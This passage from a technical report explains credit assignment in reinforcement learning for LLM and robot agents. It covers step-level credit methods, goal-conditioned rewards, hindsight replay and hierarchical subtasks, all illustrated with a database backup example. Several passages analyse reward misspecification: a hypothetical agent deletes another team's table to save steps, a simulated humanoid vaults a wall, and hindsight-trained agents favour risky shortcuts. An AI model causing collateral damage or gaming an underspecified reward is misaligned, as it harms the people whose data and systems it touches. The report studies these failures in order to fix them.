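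Combining run-level and step-level credit seems to work better than using either alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several mixtures on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 85.9% with run-level credit alone, 84.6% with step-level credit alone, and 93.1% with an equal mixture. Putting more weight on step credit where the model's own response was more surprising raised this to 96.9%, but randomly shuffling those weights among the steps in each run gave only 88.5%. These results come from the best checkpoints in training, so the absolute figures are probably a little high.

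### TRACE

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid the need for matching states. Their agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents, and the training program knows the correct answer. It uses that answer to measure progress after each tool call:

1. It cuts the run at every tool call.
2. At each cut, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the run so far, and the program computes the average log-probability that this model gives to each token of the correct answer.
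3. It turns the average into a gap $d_k$, which is minus the log-probability plus a small constant. A smaller gap means that the answer has become easier to predict.
4. The credit for a tool call is the logarithm of the gap before it divided by the gap after it.
5. The program averages this credit with the credits for the next two calls, giving later calls less weight, and adds a fifth of the result to the GRPO credit. Calls near the end also get extra credit or blame for the final answer.

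The credit in step 4 is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A call that adds nothing gets 0, and one that makes the answer harder to predict gets a negative credit. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so redundant calls cannot raise it.

Looking ahead matters because a search may return only a list of links. Suppose a search leaves the gap at 4, the agent then opens a document that reduces it to 1, and the next call changes nothing. The single-step credits are 0, 1.39 and 0. Averaging them with a discount of 0.8 per call gives the search 0.45, which is a share of the credit for the document it found. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses the exact cancellation.

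The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply here because an action gets credit only for changes in the next few calls, not over the whole run. The method therefore depends on good estimates of progress.

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with up to 60 tool calls per run. They used the same data, tools and final reward for every method. Among the baselines, GSPO changes how GRPO weights its updates, and GiGRPO is a version of GiGPO. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed document collection, and average accuracy over that test and three on the open web.

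| Training method | 4B model: BrowseComp-Plus | 4B model: average | 30B model: BrowseComp-Plus | 30B model: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 13.4% | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 29.5% | 36.4% | 32.5% |
| GSPO | 29.7% | 28.2% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGRPO | 27.7% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 34.0% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

Training on final results accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models. TRACE adds another 3 to 6 points on BrowseComp-Plus over the best alternative. Its performance also depends on the settings. With the longest look-ahead tested, the smaller model scored 28.9%, slightly below GRPO, and giving the step credits too much weight reduced its score to 31.1%. The controlled comparisons are single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

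TRACE can reward a useful step even in a failed run, because a relevant document still makes the correct answer easier to predict. The method requires a short answer that the trainer knows in advance. The database task produces a change to the database instead of such an answer, and a model's ability to predict a sentence such as "the table is gone" is little evidence of whether a backup exists.

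### Hindsight for language agents

HCAPO, from Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses the agent's own model to estimate hindsight probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task several times, eight in the main experiments.
2. The program adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and computes how probable the model now finds each action that it took.
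3. It divides each action's score by the average score in the run and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. It multiplies the ratio by the discounted final reward.
5. It standardises the results across the group and adds them to the GRPO credit. In successful runs, it replaces negative corrections with 0.

Suppose the database agent succeeds, and its model scores the backup 0.6 and the deletion 0.9. Their average is 0.75, so the ratios are 0.8 and 1.2. The deletion gets more credit even though the run needed both steps. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern in ALFWorld, where the model sometimes gave low scores to preparatory actions such as walking to the right place. They added an optional smoothing step that averages each action's credit with the next one's. If we ignore the discount, this raises the backup's ratio to 1.

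On ALFWorld, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 77.6% of tasks with GRPO, 90.8% with GiGPO and 91.4% with HCAPO. Smoothing raised HCAPO's success rate to 96.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the three methods' success rates were 66.1%, 72.8% and 73.8%, respectively. Scoring the actions took about 8% of the training time, since the model only processed existing runs and didn't generate new ones.

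These figures are averages over three random seeds. Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier papers rather than rerunning those methods, but they used the same settings, so the large gap between HCAPO and GRPO is fairly convincing. Without smoothing, the gap between HCAPO and GiGPO is smaller than the variation between seeds.

HCAPO also departs from the original theory in how it computes the ratio. The theory compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, while HCAPO compares the action's score with the average for the same run. Suppose the agent always begins by listing the tables. Knowing the result does not change this action's probability, so its ratio should be 1. But its score is close to 1 and probably above the run's average, so HCAPO would give it extra credit.

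Step 4 also limits HCAPO in failed runs, where the final reward is 0 and the ratio therefore has no effect on any step. If the agent backs up and then stops, HCAPO still penalizes the backup.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares steps across successful and failed runs. The agent summarises its work from time to time and cites the turns it relied on. In a successful run, cited turns get extra credit, and more still if several successful runs and no failed ones cite a similar turn. If a failed run cites it too, the extra credit disappears. Turns that only failed runs cite can get a larger penalty. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model, but the test had 83 questions, so these gains amount to only about seven and five questions.

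The rule suits steps that help on their own. In the database example, if both runs with a backup cited it, the backup would lose its extra credit because one of those runs failed, even though no run can succeed without a backup. The rule assumes, as Yin and colleagues state, that the turns of a run contribute independently to the result.

### What would have happened otherwise?

So far, "credit" has meant a change in predicted success, a ratio of probabilities and a weight on citations. Zhang proposes a definition that makes it a causal question. Restore the exact situation before a step, run the task once with the action that the agent took and once with an alternative, and compare the results:

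$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{run with } a) - R(\text{run with } a')\big]$$

Both runs start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules, including the policy that acts afterwards, the time limit, the scoring method and the treatment of chance.

An action's credit depends on the policy that follows, as its value does, and also on the alternative it is compared with. In the database example, the backup's credit is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if the alternative is stopping at once. If the alternative is a random draw from the agent's policy at the start, the credit is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is the ordinary advantage.

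Zhang proves that averaging such paired runs gives an unbiased estimate of this credit if the state is the same. Copying the text of a conversation back into a model may not be enough, because the files, the database and any hidden state of the running program also have to match. For a mathematics problem the text is nearly the whole state, so the VinePPO method can generate several continuations from points within a solution. An agent that has sent an email or changed a live website may be unable to restore the earlier state.

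Without restoration, even a perfect record of the text may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an example that can be applied to a choice between local and remote backups. A server is in day mode or night mode with equal probability, and the log doesn't record which. Something outside the log makes the agent choose a local backup in day mode and a remote one in night mode, and every run succeeds.

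Two worlds would produce this log. In one, remote backups always work and local backups work only during the day. Always choosing remote would succeed every time and always choosing local would succeed half the time, so the credit for choosing remote is +0.5. In the other, local backups always work and remote backups work only at night, so the credit for choosing remote is −0.5. Because both worlds produce the same histories, actions and rewards in the same proportions, neither more runs of the same kind nor a better estimator would help determine which credit is correct.

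The proof shows only what can happen, so some logs may still be useful. Zhang notes that a comparison from logs is valid if, given the recorded history, the choice of action is unrelated to anything hidden that affects the result, and if each action had some chance of occurring. An agent meets the first condition if it picks its actions at random from a policy that sees only the logged text. The comparison may be invalid when the log leaves out something that influenced the choice, such as earlier text that the program has since cut or another agent's decision. A judge who knows how the two backup systems work could also settle the question, but that knowledge would come from outside the log.

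By this standard, TRACE and HCAPO do not measure causal credit. TRACE measures how predictable an answer has become to a frozen model, and HCAPO measures how plausible the agent's model rates an action after the fact. The benchmark results suggest that either can be useful for training. Zhang would want someone to check such estimates against reruns before treating them as evidence that a step caused a success.

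### Training on the final score alone

In *T1* (September 2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, such as repairing software, without rewarding individual turns. At the end of each run, a program tests the result, and the reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20. They call this a dense process reward because it gives partial credit for incomplete work, but this report classes it as an outcome reward because the agent gets it only once, on its last token.

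After learning from examples, the model solved 49.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Reinforcement learning raised this to 64.0%, the best score among the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on this benchmark every ten training steps. Scores between steps 20 and 60 were 55% to 57%, still clearly above the starting point.

T1 nevertheless assigns different credit to different steps. A second model of the same size, called a critic, learns to predict the final score from the run so far. Yang and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so the credit for a step is the final score minus the critic's prediction just before it:

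$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

With a perfect critic, this method would give the two backups in the four database runs 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The next steps would get +0.5 for deleting and −0.5 for stopping. Compared with GRPO, the critic corrects the baseline for the later step, but one backup still gets positive credit and the other negative. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would give both backups +0.25, but could introduce bias if the critic were inaccurate.

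The critic therefore has to predict returns well. When Yang and colleagues began reinforcement learning with an untrained critic, its predictions at first added far more variation than they removed. After a separate warm-up on other tasks, the critic explained 71% to 86% of the variation in returns for most of the run. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, however, the agent's reward stayed flat even as the critic's predictions improved.

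With the same tasks and reward, GRPO solved 51.7% of Terminal-Bench after both 10 and 20 training steps, compared with 56.2% for the method with a critic after 10 steps. This favours the critic, but GRPO had little time to improve, and the main run made its largest later gains from step 70 onwards. GRPO also had to repeat each task several times, so each step covered fewer different tasks.

T1 shows that an agent can improve a good deal on multi-step tasks without a reward for each turn, but it is weaker evidence about very long runs. Although the system allows more than 300 tool calls, training runs averaged about 10 at first and 21 later. The training program also cancelled the slowest runs to save time, including 48 of 561 in one step that Yang and colleagues measured. Those were probably among the runs where credit assignment is hardest.

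T1's result cannot show whether step credit would have helped further, because nobody trained the same model on the same tasks using step credit. T1's gain of 14.6 points cannot be meaningfully compared with TRACE's gain over GRPO, because the models, tasks, rewards and starting points all differ. T1's result also cannot separate the effect of the partial credit from that of the training data or the critic. Yang and colleagues say they have not yet run a comparison that changes only the reward.

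*AttnSR* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer. It compared two agents with 7 billion parameters, both trained with a critic and a reward for the final result. One also received rewards at intermediate steps, in proportion to how much attention those steps got from the model's later steps. These step rewards added up to a positive total if the run did better than a running average and a negative total if it did worse. On ALFWorld, the agent with step rewards had a success rate of 97.1%, compared with 91.2% for the other, and failed 8 of 274 tasks rather than 24. When the step rewards simply increased towards the end of the run, the success rate was only 92.3%, which suggests that it matters which steps get the reward.

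The gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller, from 28.6% to 30.9% on simulated science experiments and from 40.2% to 41.0% on WebShop, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The tests also treat each trained agent as fixed, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Even so, the ALFWorld result suggests that step rewards can help even when a critic is already present. Attention is only a rough guide to credit, as the paper cautions, because a later step can attend closely to an earlier one that contributed nothing to the result.

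## What changes when the reward depends on a stated goal?

The credit-assignment methods in the previous section all use a fixed definition of success. But as the first section showed, a run that counts as a failure for one user can be exactly what another wants.

A goal-conditioned reward therefore takes the goal $g$ as an input. A common version costs the agent 1 for every step that leaves the goal unmet:

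$$r_g(s,a,s') = 0 \text{ if } s' \text{ satisfies } g, \text{ and } -1 \text{ otherwise}$$

The policy also receives the goal, so it becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, and the value of an action depends on the goal too:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, g]$$

In the database example, one user's goal is "archive" (a backup exists and the table is gone) and the other's is "copy" (a backup exists and the table is intact). The agent has made the backup and has one step left, in which it can delete the table or wait.

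| Action | Value for "archive" | Value for "copy" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | −1 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 |

Anyone who scores the deletion without knowing the goal will be wrong for one of the users.

### Universal value functions

If a database has 20 tables and the agent can keep or delete each one, there are more than a million possible end states. Learning a separate value function for each one as a goal would be impractical. A universal value function, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a single model that takes both the state and the goal as input. It can estimate values for combinations of state and goal that were not in its training data, so what the agent learns about handling one table can help it handle another.

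*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) points out that Q-learning with a goal-dependent reward is ordinary Q-learning with the goal added to the state. The goal has the same role as the backup flag, except that it stays fixed throughout a run.

The agent still learns nothing until it reaches a goal, which may almost never happen by chance. In a noisy environment with $n$ dimensions, the probability of landing within a distance $\epsilon$ of a particular goal shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^n$. With six dimensions, halving $\epsilon$ makes this 64 times less likely. In Blier and Ollivier's test, a universal value function could no longer learn at six dimensions.

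### Hindsight experience replay

A run that misses its goal still ends somewhere, and it shows how to get there. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Choose a goal and let the agent pursue it for one run.
2. Store every step of the run, with its reward for that goal.
3. Choose one or more goals that the run did reach, such as its final state.
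4. Recompute the reward of each step for the new goal, and store the steps again with that goal.
5. Train the agent on a random sample of both kinds of record.

Suppose the database agent has three steps to reach the goal "archive". It lists the tables, makes a backup and then waits. The run fails, but its final state satisfies the goal "copy".

| Step | Reward for "archive" | Reward for "copy" |
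|---|---|---|
| List the tables | −1 | −1 |
| Back up | −1 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 |

In the original record, every step looks equally bad. The relabelled one shows that making a backup achieves "copy" and that listing the tables doesn't. (Hindsight credit assignment, by contrast, keeps the goal and revises the credit for each action.)

Relabelling is possible because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines rely on a similar fact. Relabelling also requires a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, and access to the reward function itself, so that the program can compute rewards for goals the agent wasn't pursuing at the time.

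Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a string of $n$ bits, and the agent has to match a target string. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until the strings match. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it for strings of up to 50 bits, which have about $10^{15}$ possible settings.

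They then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. In half of the training attempts at lifting, the box started in the gripper. Averaged over five training runs, the learning algorithm, DDPG, solved none of the tasks alone but solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling. For sliding, results were near-perfect only when the new goals were states from later in the same attempt. Four or eight relabelled records for every original one worked best.

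The lifting policy then ran on a physical robot without further training and succeeded in two out of five attempts. It had learned from exact positions and was sensitive to small errors in the camera's estimates. After retraining with random position errors of about 1 centimetre, it succeeded in all five attempts. Five attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but this was an early demonstration that a robot could learn such skills from a reward that indicated only success or failure.

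Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the object's distance from its target, and the arm failed every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push would lower its reward. The distance rewards replaced the reward for success instead of being added to it, so this result isn't evidence against potential-based shaping.

### A value function from a classifier

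Hindsight replay still needs a rule for when a state counts as reaching a goal. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, removed the reward function from training. They instead trained a classifier on recorded runs to predict whether a given state came after a given action in the same run.

For each state and action, the program draws one state from later in the same run, with nearer states more likely, at a rate set by $\gamma$. It also draws a later state from a random point in the data. The classifier learns to tell the two apart. If it does so as well as possible, its score $f$ satisfies

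$$e^{f(s,a,g)} = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

Here $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability of drawing $g$ from the states that follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(g)$ is the probability of drawing $g$ as the random state.

Suppose the "archive" state makes up 40% of the states drawn from after a backup and 10% of randomly drawn states. The ratio for backing up is then 4. If "archive" makes up 5% of the states drawn from after listing the tables, the ratio for listing is 0.5. The denominator is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it and choose the action with the highest score.

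The 40% is also a value in the usual sense, because it is the discounted share of future time the agent spends in the "archive" state, which equals the expected return from a reward of $1-\gamma$ for each step there. The classifier has therefore learned a value function, up to a constant, without anyone writing a reward. People still have to choose the goal and decide which parts of the state belong to it. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' mazes, for example, the goal included only the robot's position.

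The classifier also estimates the value for a slightly different policy from the one the agent needs. The recorded runs pursued many different goals, so the classifier estimates how often $g$ follows an action, averaged over all of them. If most agents that made a backup were pursuing "copy", few of them went on to delete the table, so the classifier would give a backup a low value for "archive". Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method improves the policy if the program discards runs that would have been much more or less likely had the agent been pursuing the goal it reached. They left this filter out of their main experiments because it could make results worse.

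Even so, the method did better than earlier ones on most of the tasks. It was the only one to make progress on moving an object between two bins, but it succeeded less than half the time when the robot had to work from camera images.

### Scaling it up

Most reinforcement learning uses networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with far deeper networks. For five of their ten simulated tasks, the table shows the training time and how many of the 1,000 steps in a run the agent spent near its goal.

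| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 10 → 20 hours |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 | 2 → 12 hours |
| Humanoid goes to a target | 13 | 649 | 1.5 → 11 hours |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 9 → 47 hours |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 | 12 → 50 hours |

Performance on the last task improved roughly a thousandfold, but the agent still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid threw itself towards the target with a 4-layer network and walked upright with a 16-layer one. In the U-shaped maze, results kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though training at that depth took about 40 times as long as training a 4-layer network.

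Depth barely helped the standard algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried, which suggests that the contrastive objective is part of the explanation. The deep contrastive agents beat every alternative on eight of the ten tasks, all except the two humanoid mazes. Depth also didn't help reliably when agents learned only from a fixed set of recorded runs. On two of three such tasks, going from 4 layers to 64 made performance much worse.

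Long routes remained difficult. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict when the agent would first reach the goal, counting runs that ended too early as partial evidence. With at most 32 layers, their agents clearly outperformed the 64-layer contrastive agents on 7 of 12 tasks and did worse on only one, a hard pushing task. In a maze four times the usual size, their agents reached the goal more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for contrastive agents.

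### What an end state leaves out

With a 256-layer network, Wang and colleagues' humanoid learned to vault over the wall in the U-shaped maze. The goal was only a position, so vaulting counted as much as walking around. That is harmless in a simulator, but elsewhere a goal that specifies only the outcome can lead an agent to do damage on the way. Suppose the database agent needs space for its backup. It can request more storage, which takes several steps, or delete another team's table, which takes one. Both routes end in "archive", so the reward of −1 per step favours the deletion.

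The designer can fix this by expanding the goal to "a backup exists, this table is gone and all the others are intact". This works for any damage that the designer anticipates and that is visible in the final state. A requirement that nothing else has changed would often be impossible to meet, because other programs also write to the database.

Some requirements concern more than one moment. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe a goal as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues tested both kinds of goal. When the goal was only to reach a target, their humanoid did so in every run, but it lunged at full speed, fell over and spent almost no time there. A robot arm hit a cube so hard that the cube passed through the target without stopping.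 They then changed the goal to staying at the target for several steps in a row. When the requirement was 32 steps, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of its 1,000 steps at the target. When it was 20 steps, the arm spent about 800 there.

Another way to ask for a controlled arrival is to include speed in the goal. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mobile robot whose goal includes a location and a velocity of zero.

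If the damage leaves no trace in the final state, as when the database was offline for an hour, either the goal has to cover the whole run or the state has to record the outage. Neither change makes it possible to express the limit on average downtime from the second section.

Larger goals are also harder to reach, because each extra condition lowers the chance of meeting all of them by luck. Relabelling helps less as well. If the agent deletes another team's table, the relabelled goal includes that deletion, so training on that run teaches the agent how to cause the damage.

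### Lucky actions

Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight replay introduces no bias if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. When chance affects the outcome, the method can favour risky actions, because relabelling treats each failure as a success at reaching a different goal.

Suppose the database agent has ten steps to reach "archive". A careful procedure always takes three steps, for a return of −2, since the third step meets the goal. A quick script finishes in one step half the time, for a return of 0. Otherwise, it crashes the database for the rest of the run, for a return of −10. The script's true average return is −5, so the careful procedure is better.

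Suppose 100 runs begin with the script, and the program stores that step once with the original goal and four times with goals from later in the run. The 50 successes produce 250 records with "archive" as the goal. The 50 crashes produce only 50, because their other 200 records have "crashed database" as the goal. The script therefore appears to work in 250 of the 300 "archive" records, or 83%. Its estimated value is about −1.7, which is better than −2, so the agent learns to use it.

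In *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Schroecker and Isbell (2020) used hindsight replay to train an agent on a grid with a cliff, where random slips could send it over the edge. The agent took the short path beside the cliff instead of the safer long one. Schramm and colleagues saw the same preference for the riskier route on a grid with a shortcut that had a 75% chance of disabling the robot. In a more extreme example, Blier and Ollivier added an action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there, and an agent trained with hindsight replay learned to choose that action every time.

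The distortion comes from which records the program keeps for each goal, so a longer goal description doesn't help. Schramm and colleagues correct it by giving more weight to the outcomes that relabelling makes too rare. They also limit the weights, which reduces noise but leaves some bias. Schroecker and Isbell instead estimate the probability that each goal follows an action, so every crash lowers the estimate for "archive". The contrastive method estimates the same kind of probability and should share this advantage, although its estimate is still an average over runs with different goals.

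### Who decides whether the goal was met?

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a description for the agent paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. In the robot-arm experiments, the function was trivial because the simulator provided the box's position and the program only had to compare two positions. A goal in ordinary language, such as "tidy up the database without losing anything important", comes with no such function, so a person, a program or another model has to judge the result.

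Relabelling requires the judge to also describe what each failed run achieved instead, which is easy when the goal is a position and much harder when it is a sentence. The agent can also learn from the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts a broken backup as a real one, the program will store failed runs as successful examples of "copy", and the agent will train on them.

A more precisely worded goal leaves less to interpretation. For example, "keep a copy that restores without errors" is a better goal than "keep a copy", but somebody still has to try restoring the copy to check whether the goal was met.

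## How should the parts of a larger plan be rewarded?

In a long task, one part of an agent can set goals for another, so that the agent learns several short tasks instead of one long one. The designer then has to give each part its own reward, but every part can earn its full reward while the whole plan does badly.

### Three ways to divide a task

An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes an option by a policy for acting while it runs, the set of states where the agent may start it, and a rule for when it stops. A second policy, the controller, picks an option and, when that option stops, picks another. For the database agent, "make a backup" could be an option that stops once a copy exists.

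To the controller, an option $\omega$ is a single long action. If it runs for $N$ steps and stops in state $s'$, its value is

$$Q(s,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_{N-1} + \gamma^{N} V(s')\big]$$

A decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time like this is called semi-Markov.

Feudal control, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in the early 1990s, divides the agent into a manager and a worker. The manager chooses subgoals and receives the task's reward. The worker chooses actions and is rewarded only for reaching the subgoal, even if the subgoal was a poor choice. The worker is therefore a goal-conditioned agent whose goals come from another policy.

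MAXQ divides the value of a task as well as the behaviour. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper that first appeared around 2000, writes the value of starting subtask $a$ as part of a larger task $i$ as

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent expects to collect during the subtask, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it expects afterwards, until the larger task is finished.

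In Dietterich's example, a taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, who is seven moves from the destination. Collecting the passenger takes a move and a pickup, so $V = -2$. Delivering them takes seven moves and a drop-off and adds 20, so $C = 12$. The total is 10. The method splits the −2 in the same way, into −1 for driving to the passenger and −1 for the pickup that completes the subtask.

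The split lets each subtask ignore much of the state. Collecting the passenger doesn't depend on their destination, and the taxi can use the same driving subtask to reach both the passenger and the destination.

### The nearest door

A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move gives a reward of -1. Dietterich divides the task into "leave the room" and "go to the goal". The first subtask ends at either door, and both doors give the same extra reward of 0.

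In his example, the rest of the trip is worth −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot is four moves from the upper door and two from the lower.

| Door | Reward for getting there | Value from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Lower | −2 | −6 | −8 |

The policy for leaving the room picks the lower door, and the policy for the second room then takes the shortest route to the goal. Each policy solves its own subtask correctly, but the robot makes eight moves instead of six.

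Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy the division into subtasks allows. Here that policy goes through the upper door. A hierarchically optimal policy may still fall short of the best possible policy, since the division itself can rule out good behaviour.

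The reward for leaving the room did not include the value of what came next. If the designer adds −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for ending at the lower, the totals become −6 for the upper door and −8 for the lower, so the upper door is correctly preferred. The added values are also the ideal potentials for the two doors. Potential-based shaping sets the potential to 0 at the end of a run, but a subtask usually ends before the run does, so setting it to 0 there discards the information about what comes next.

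The loss can be much larger than two extra moves. Suppose the database agent's backup subtask ends as soon as a copy exists anywhere. A copy on the same server earns −1 and a copy on another server earns −3, so the subtask chooses the same server. But this time, deleting the table wipes the whole server. If the rest of the agent knows only that a backup exists, it then deletes the table and destroys the backup too, for a total of −1 − 20 = −21. If it knows where the subtask puts its copies, the best it can do is stop at once, for 0. Copying to the other server and then deleting the table would have earned −3 + 10 = +7.

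### Giving the subtask what it lacks

The right reward for ending a subtask in a given state is that state's value to the larger task, which the agent doesn't know until it has solved the larger task. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed in 1995 that the designer guess these values, solve all the subtasks, recalculate the values from the result and repeat. Dietterich reports that the method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy but has to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving it once without subtasks.

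In his own experiments, he gave a reward of 0 for ending in an acceptable state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This worked well, but he found it easy to define the acceptable states wrongly. For example, suppose the robot can also move west, and the second subtask counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left-hand room, leaves it again and repeats this forever.

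*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes another solution, in which a MAXQ designer recovers hierarchical optimality where it matters by passing the relevant features of the state to a subtask as parameters. The robot could learn "leave the room, given that the goal is at the top". But it would then have to learn separately how to leave for each position of the goal, which the division was meant to avoid. Dietterich regards this as a direct trade-off. A subtask that ignores its context can be reused in many plans but may be suboptimal in all of them.

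The designer can also replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, one for each door, and let the higher-level policy choose between them. Each subtask then has only one successful end state, which avoids the problem of rewarding different end states equally. A feudal manager does this whenever it sets a particular place as the subgoal. But the manager then has more choices to learn about, and the subgoal has to specify everything that matters later. If the robot must arrive at the door slowly enough to turn, a subgoal that specifies only the robot's position is incomplete.

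### A manager whose worker keeps changing

When the manager and the worker learn at the same time, the manager's experience goes out of date. Suppose the manager of a walking robot asks it to move 5 metres east, and an untrained worker manages only 1 metre. The program records that asking for 5 metres produces 1. After a week of training, the same request produces 5 metres, although the environment hasn't changed. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, compare this to a manager and worker whose shared vocabulary keeps changing meaning.

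Discarding old records would solve the problem, but it wastes data. HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, changes the request in the record instead. At regular intervals its manager chooses a desired change $g_t$ in the robot's position and posture, and the worker's reward is higher the closer it gets:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

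To update an old record, the program compares ten candidate requests and picks the one that would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions. The candidates are the original request, the change that actually occurred and eight random variations on that change. In the example, the best match is probably a request for about 1 metre, so the corrected record shows the manager requesting 1 metre and the worker achieving it.

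HIRO learned to make a simulated four-legged robot push a block aside to reach a target. It needed a few million steps of experience, equivalent to a few days of real time. HIRO's correction is inexact, though. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that the current worker often cannot reproduce the old actions under any request. The worker's first action leads to a slightly different state, and the errors accumulate from there. The paper proposes simulating the current worker with a learned model of the environment and choosing the request whose simulated actions best match the old ones.

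HAC, another method from the same period, replaces the manager's subgoal in its records with the state the worker reached. Gürtler and colleagues prove that, if subgoals specify the full state, the relabelled records no longer depend on how good the worker was when the program collected them. But the worker reaches every subgoal in these records, so the manager would never learn from them that some subgoals are impossible. HAC therefore leaves some attempts unaltered and penalises the manager when the worker misses the subgoal.

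Neither kind of relabelling accounts for how long the worker took. Suppose a robot has to step onto a moving platform. A slow worker reaches the edge as the platform arrives, so the manager learns to send it there. Once the worker gets faster, it arrives too early and the manager's plan stops working. Gürtler and colleagues let the manager specify when the worker should arrive as well as where, and reward the worker only for being there at that time. Their agents learned three tasks of this kind on which an existing subgoal method found no stable solution. The proof that this removes the problem assumes that the agent doesn't affect the rest of the environment between the moments the manager chooses.

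### The cost of finishing what you started

An agent can also lose reward by completing a subtask that is no longer useful. Suppose the database agent starts a five-step backup, and another program finishes its own backup after the agent's first step. An agent that always completes its options will spend four more steps making an unnecessary copy.

Dietterich saw this in a version of the taxi task in which passengers sometimes changed their destination. MAXQ, with subtasks that ignored irrelevant parts of the state, took about 40,000 steps to find the best policy that its division into subtasks allowed. Ordinary Q-learning needed twice as many steps to do equally well, but it then went on to reach the true optimum, while the MAXQ taxi reacted slowly to passengers who changed their minds. The gap closed when the taxi was allowed to choose afresh at every step, using the values it had already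 learned and continued to update.

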